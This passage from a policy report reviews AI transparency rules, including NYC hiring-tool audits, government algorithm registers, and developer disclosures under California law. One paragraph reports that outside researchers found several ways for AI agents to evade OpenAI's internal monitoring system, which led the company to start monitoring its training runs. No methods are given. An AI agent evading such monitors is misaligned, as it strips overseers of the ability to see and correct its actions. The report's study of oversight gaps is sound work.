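Under this extreme assumption, the true value might have been below 0.8 for 70% of the published ratios the researchers could test. If the unidentified applicants resembled the identified ones, the figure was 28%. The researchers accept that the extreme case is unlikely, but nobody can tell from the audits which figure is closer to the truth.

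Some audits had little to do with the employer that posted them. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers, so a company can rely on an audit that includes none of its own applicants. JetBlue, Pfizer and two other companies appeared to have posted some identical results for tools supplied by HireVue. When real data is scarce, the law also allows test data. Some audits used scores from a random number generator, which can make a tool look perfectly fair without measuring it at all.

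Changes were also hard to track. Employers sometimes replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, and one report disappeared before the researchers had saved it properly. Of the 25 reports they found for 2023, only 13 were followed by a 2024 report.

In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law ineffective, after examining the period from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city agency responsible had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible violations in the same documents. The auditors also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's general helpline, and 75% of them never reached the agency.

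The agency agreed to adopt most of the auditors' recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency has since gained a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a research division whose interests include algorithmic decisions. A new mayor is responsible for much of that expansion, so the comptroller's criticism may not have caused it. When Gerchick and colleagues published in 2025, they knew of no enforcement action under the law.

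### Government registers

An algorithm register is a public list of the automated systems that an organisation or government uses. Omissions should be easier to notice than in New York, because everything is in one place.

Canada released a register of federal AI systems in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries. They came from 42 of the more than 200 federal organisations, and it is unclear how many of the others use no AI. About 86% of the systems were for government employees, and many of these systems did tasks such as searching, summarising or translating documents. Only 21% used personal information, but another 24% of entries did not specify what data the system used.

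Chinook, a tool that immigration officers use to process visa and permit applications, is not listed by name in the register, though Das and colleagues say it could be there under another description. Lawyers and researchers have criticised the tool for years. The immigration department has said that Chinook is not AI, which may explain the omission, but an applicant who is refused a visa has the same reason to know about it whatever the department calls it.

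Even a listed system can remain obscure to the people it affects. Canada's border agency uses a listed system to flag high-risk travellers and goods. The system draws on 28 stores of personal information, more than any other in the register, but its entry includes almost nothing about how officers review a flag. A traveller whom officers keep stopping could learn that the system exists, but not whether a flag obliges an officer to search her. Canada also requires federal bodies to assess the impact of automated decision systems and publish the results, but Das and colleagues cite a study that found published assessments for only 4% of 303 government tools.

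The UK's register of algorithmic tools grew quickly once publication became mandatory. The government introduced its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template for describing these tools, in November 2021. Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) counted 59 published records in May 2025, 53 of them from the previous 12 months, so government bodies had published only six in the first two and a half years. By late 2023, 32 of 87 government bodies surveyed by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, had said they were already using AI. Some of their tools would have been too minor to need a record, but six records were far too few.

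The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) sets central rules for which organisations and tools need a record. A minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026) says these are tools that significantly influence decisions or interact with the public. By spring 2026, there were 125 records. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI website, reports that the government had met its target of publishing a record for every relevant tool it had identified in its departments by March 2025. The target did not cover the many public bodies attached to those departments, or any tools that had not been identified.

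California's first inventory was the least credible. A 2023 law requires the state's technology department to list every "high-risk" system that helps make important decisions about people in areas such as jobs, health care and criminal justice. CalMatters (2025), a non-profit news organisation, reported that nearly 200 state bodies had answered the department's survey and none said they used such a system. Yet the prison service had been using COMPAS, the commercial tool for predicting reoffending, for about a decade. KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026) reported that the state's employment department had a fraud detection system that had paused benefits for 600,000 people over a few days at the end of 2020.

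The next inventory, published in June 2026, listed six systems in use, including COMPAS and an unemployment fraud tool. The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026) reports that officials surveyed 182 agencies and then interviewed those that had reported a high-risk system. Six agencies withdrew their systems after deciding that the systems did not meet the legal definition. Because officials interviewed only agencies that had reported a system, the interviews were more likely to remove systems that did not belong on the list than to find ones that an agency had left out.

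Some of the new entries could help people challenge a decision. One describes a second reoffending score, from 1 to 5, based on a person's criminal record. A score of 5 bars a prisoner from certain community programmes before release. The prison service cannot change an automated score, so a prisoner who thinks hers is wrong must appeal to the county that reported her record. Without the entry, she could waste months appealing to the prison. Another entry, on software that California State University uses to detect AI-written essays, acknowledges that outside studies found false accusations, especially against people who are not native English speakers. A wrongly accused student could quote that in her defence.

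The entry on the unemployment fraud tool is less useful because it lists false positives among the measures officials monitor but gives no figures. After what happened in Michigan, a claimants' lawyer would first want to know the rate of false accusations.

The law also leaves gaps that more honest reporting by agencies could not fill. It excludes the courts, the legislature and the University of California, according to AGORA's copy of the text, *California AB 302 (2023)* (2023). The technology department notes that the law's six named categories do not include taxes. KPBS adds that the inventory omits the state's experiments with generative AI, including Poppy, an assistant for state employees.

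New York City has a similar problem with its own software. In a follow-up audit, DiNapoli found that the city still had no complete inventory and relied on agencies to report their own tools, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The city had to set up an Office of Algorithmic Accountability by June 2026 to assess these tools and handle public complaints, but by September it had announced little beyond funding for six posts.

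Since February 2025, Australia has required each federal agency to publish its own statement about AI. A year later, ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reported that many agencies' statements were hard to find or uninformative.

### Companies that develop AI models

Private developers are less open than they were in 2024, judging by the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Researchers at Stanford and other universities use it to score the makers of large AI models on 100 questions about what they disclose. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to 40 in the December 2025 edition. That edition added new questions and companies, which probably explains some of the fall. Its scores ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney. The index measures how much a company discloses, not whether the information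 is true. Shen and colleagues also point out that the intended effect of each kind of disclosure is unclear.

Since January 2026, California has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. Shen and colleagues compared the first responses. OpenAI posted a short, general description. Google posted a similarly brief one for all its generative AI services, but acknowledged that its data may include copyrighted material and personal information. Anthropic posted the most detailed summary and tried to address every item in the law. None of the summaries was specific enough for a novelist to find out whether a company had used her book.

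The legislature is largely responsible for that. Opponents argued that the bill threatened trade secrets, and lawmakers replaced "a description" of the data with "a high-level summary". They also let developers give the size of a dataset as a general range. A labour federation had backed the bill because it worried about AI that evaluates workers, but the final version covers only generative AI. The law has no enforcement provisions, so officials would have to seek penalties under more general state law.

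xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued to block the law. It argued that the required summary would give away trade secrets to competitors and that the state had not made clear how it would help consumers. Shen and colleagues see the second point as an example of the specification gap between the law's aims and what it requires.

Another California law, SB 53, has applied to developers of the most advanced models since January 2026. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks, follow that framework, and publish a report when it releases a new model. It must also report serious safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. New York's equivalent, the RAISE Act, is due to take effect in January 2027.

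An early dispute under SB 53 shows how a published promise can be useful. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied this, saying that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant for models that could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI had published such a framework before SB 53 existed, but breaking it was not illegal then.

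### What an outside evaluator could see

A company's own report is hard to check without access to its internal data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had such access at Anthropic. In November 2026 it reviewed the risk report Anthropic had published in August and concluded that the report understated how much the company's progress was accelerating.

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

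The concern may be genuine, but readers cannot judge that either. They have METR's conclusion and must take much of the reasoning on trust. This is still better than having only the company's account, because METR saw the hidden evidence and has a reputation to lose. When a company redacts a document required by SB 53, the law makes it describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years, so a regulator could compare the two versions. The law does not require companies to give outside evaluators access, so an evaluator usually depends on the permission of the company it is assessing.

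Five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic said it had reached its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It attributed this to its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not to its observations of current models, so METR's findings may not have been the reason.

### Published records that led to action

Outside access had a clearer result at OpenAI. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks in 2026 testing the system that watches OpenAI's internal AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid it. They also found that when the tests began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. METR published the findings in October. OpenAI now monitors every such run for its most capable models, though it might have made this correction anyway.

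Publishing error rates seems to have improved commercial face analysis software. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' programs for guessing a person's sex from a photograph. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini later repeated the test on new versions of the programs and added two companies the first study had not named.

| Company | Errors on darker-skinned women, first test | Errors in the later test |
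|---|---|---|
| IBM | 35% | 17% |
| Megvii | 35% | 4% |
| Microsoft | 21% | 2% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 23% |

The companies named in the first study did better than the other two, which suggests that bad publicity pushed them to improve. The study did not choose them at random, so other differences between the companies could have played a part. No disclosure law was involved. The researchers could measure the errors themselves because the companies sold access to their programs, but a job applicant cannot test an employer's hiring software in the same way.

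Disclosure has also given people grounds to sue. In February 2023, Meta's paper on its language model LLaMA listed a dataset called Books3, which contained pirated books. Three authors sued in July and cited the paper. In 2025 a judge ruled for Meta on the training claim, largely because the authors had not produced the right evidence. Without the paper, they would have struggled to show that Meta had used their work. Meta's paper on the next version came out the same month as the lawsuit and no longer named the datasets. Whether or not the lawsuit influenced that decision, other developers could see the risk of naming theirs.

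California's empty inventory also led to a correction. The state had required every agency to answer, so journalists could compare the answer "none" with what agencies had said elsewhere. When an employer in New York City posts no audit, journalists have no statement to disprove.

### Which features of a rule mattered

These rules differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of any one feature, but the comparison gives some support to letting the regulator decide what a rule covers. The UK's register grew from six records to 125 after central government made publication compulsory and set the scope itself. In New York City, employers decided what the rule covered, and few published anything. A legal definition is not enough if each organisation applies it to itself. California's agencies did so, and none recognised COMPAS as high-risk.

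A central register mainly saves outsiders work. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit their audits in a standard, machine-readable format to the regulator, which would publish them all in one place and keep old versions available. Researchers could then spend their time comparing employers, and an employer could not quietly replace an embarrassing result. But Canada's register put 409 entries in one place without making them informative about the people the systems affect.

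Verification matters more than the size of the penalty. Suppose the city catches one violation in 17, as its review of published audits would suggest if all the problems that the state's auditors found were real. Even if the city always imposed the maximum fine for a year, $547,500, an employer's expected cost would be only about $32,000. Tripling the fine would raise this to about $97,000, while catching every violation would raise it to $547,500. The UK improved its register without relying on fines, but a government can order its own departments to comply more easily than it can private companies.

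New York City could overcome null compliance by requiring every large employer to file either an audit or a signed statement that it uses no tool the law covers. The agency could then inspect a random sample of the employers that signed the statement. If it inspected 100 and found covered tools at 20, it could estimate that between about 12% and 28% of all such statements were false. Wright and colleagues could not make such an estimate for the 373 employers whose audits they did not find.
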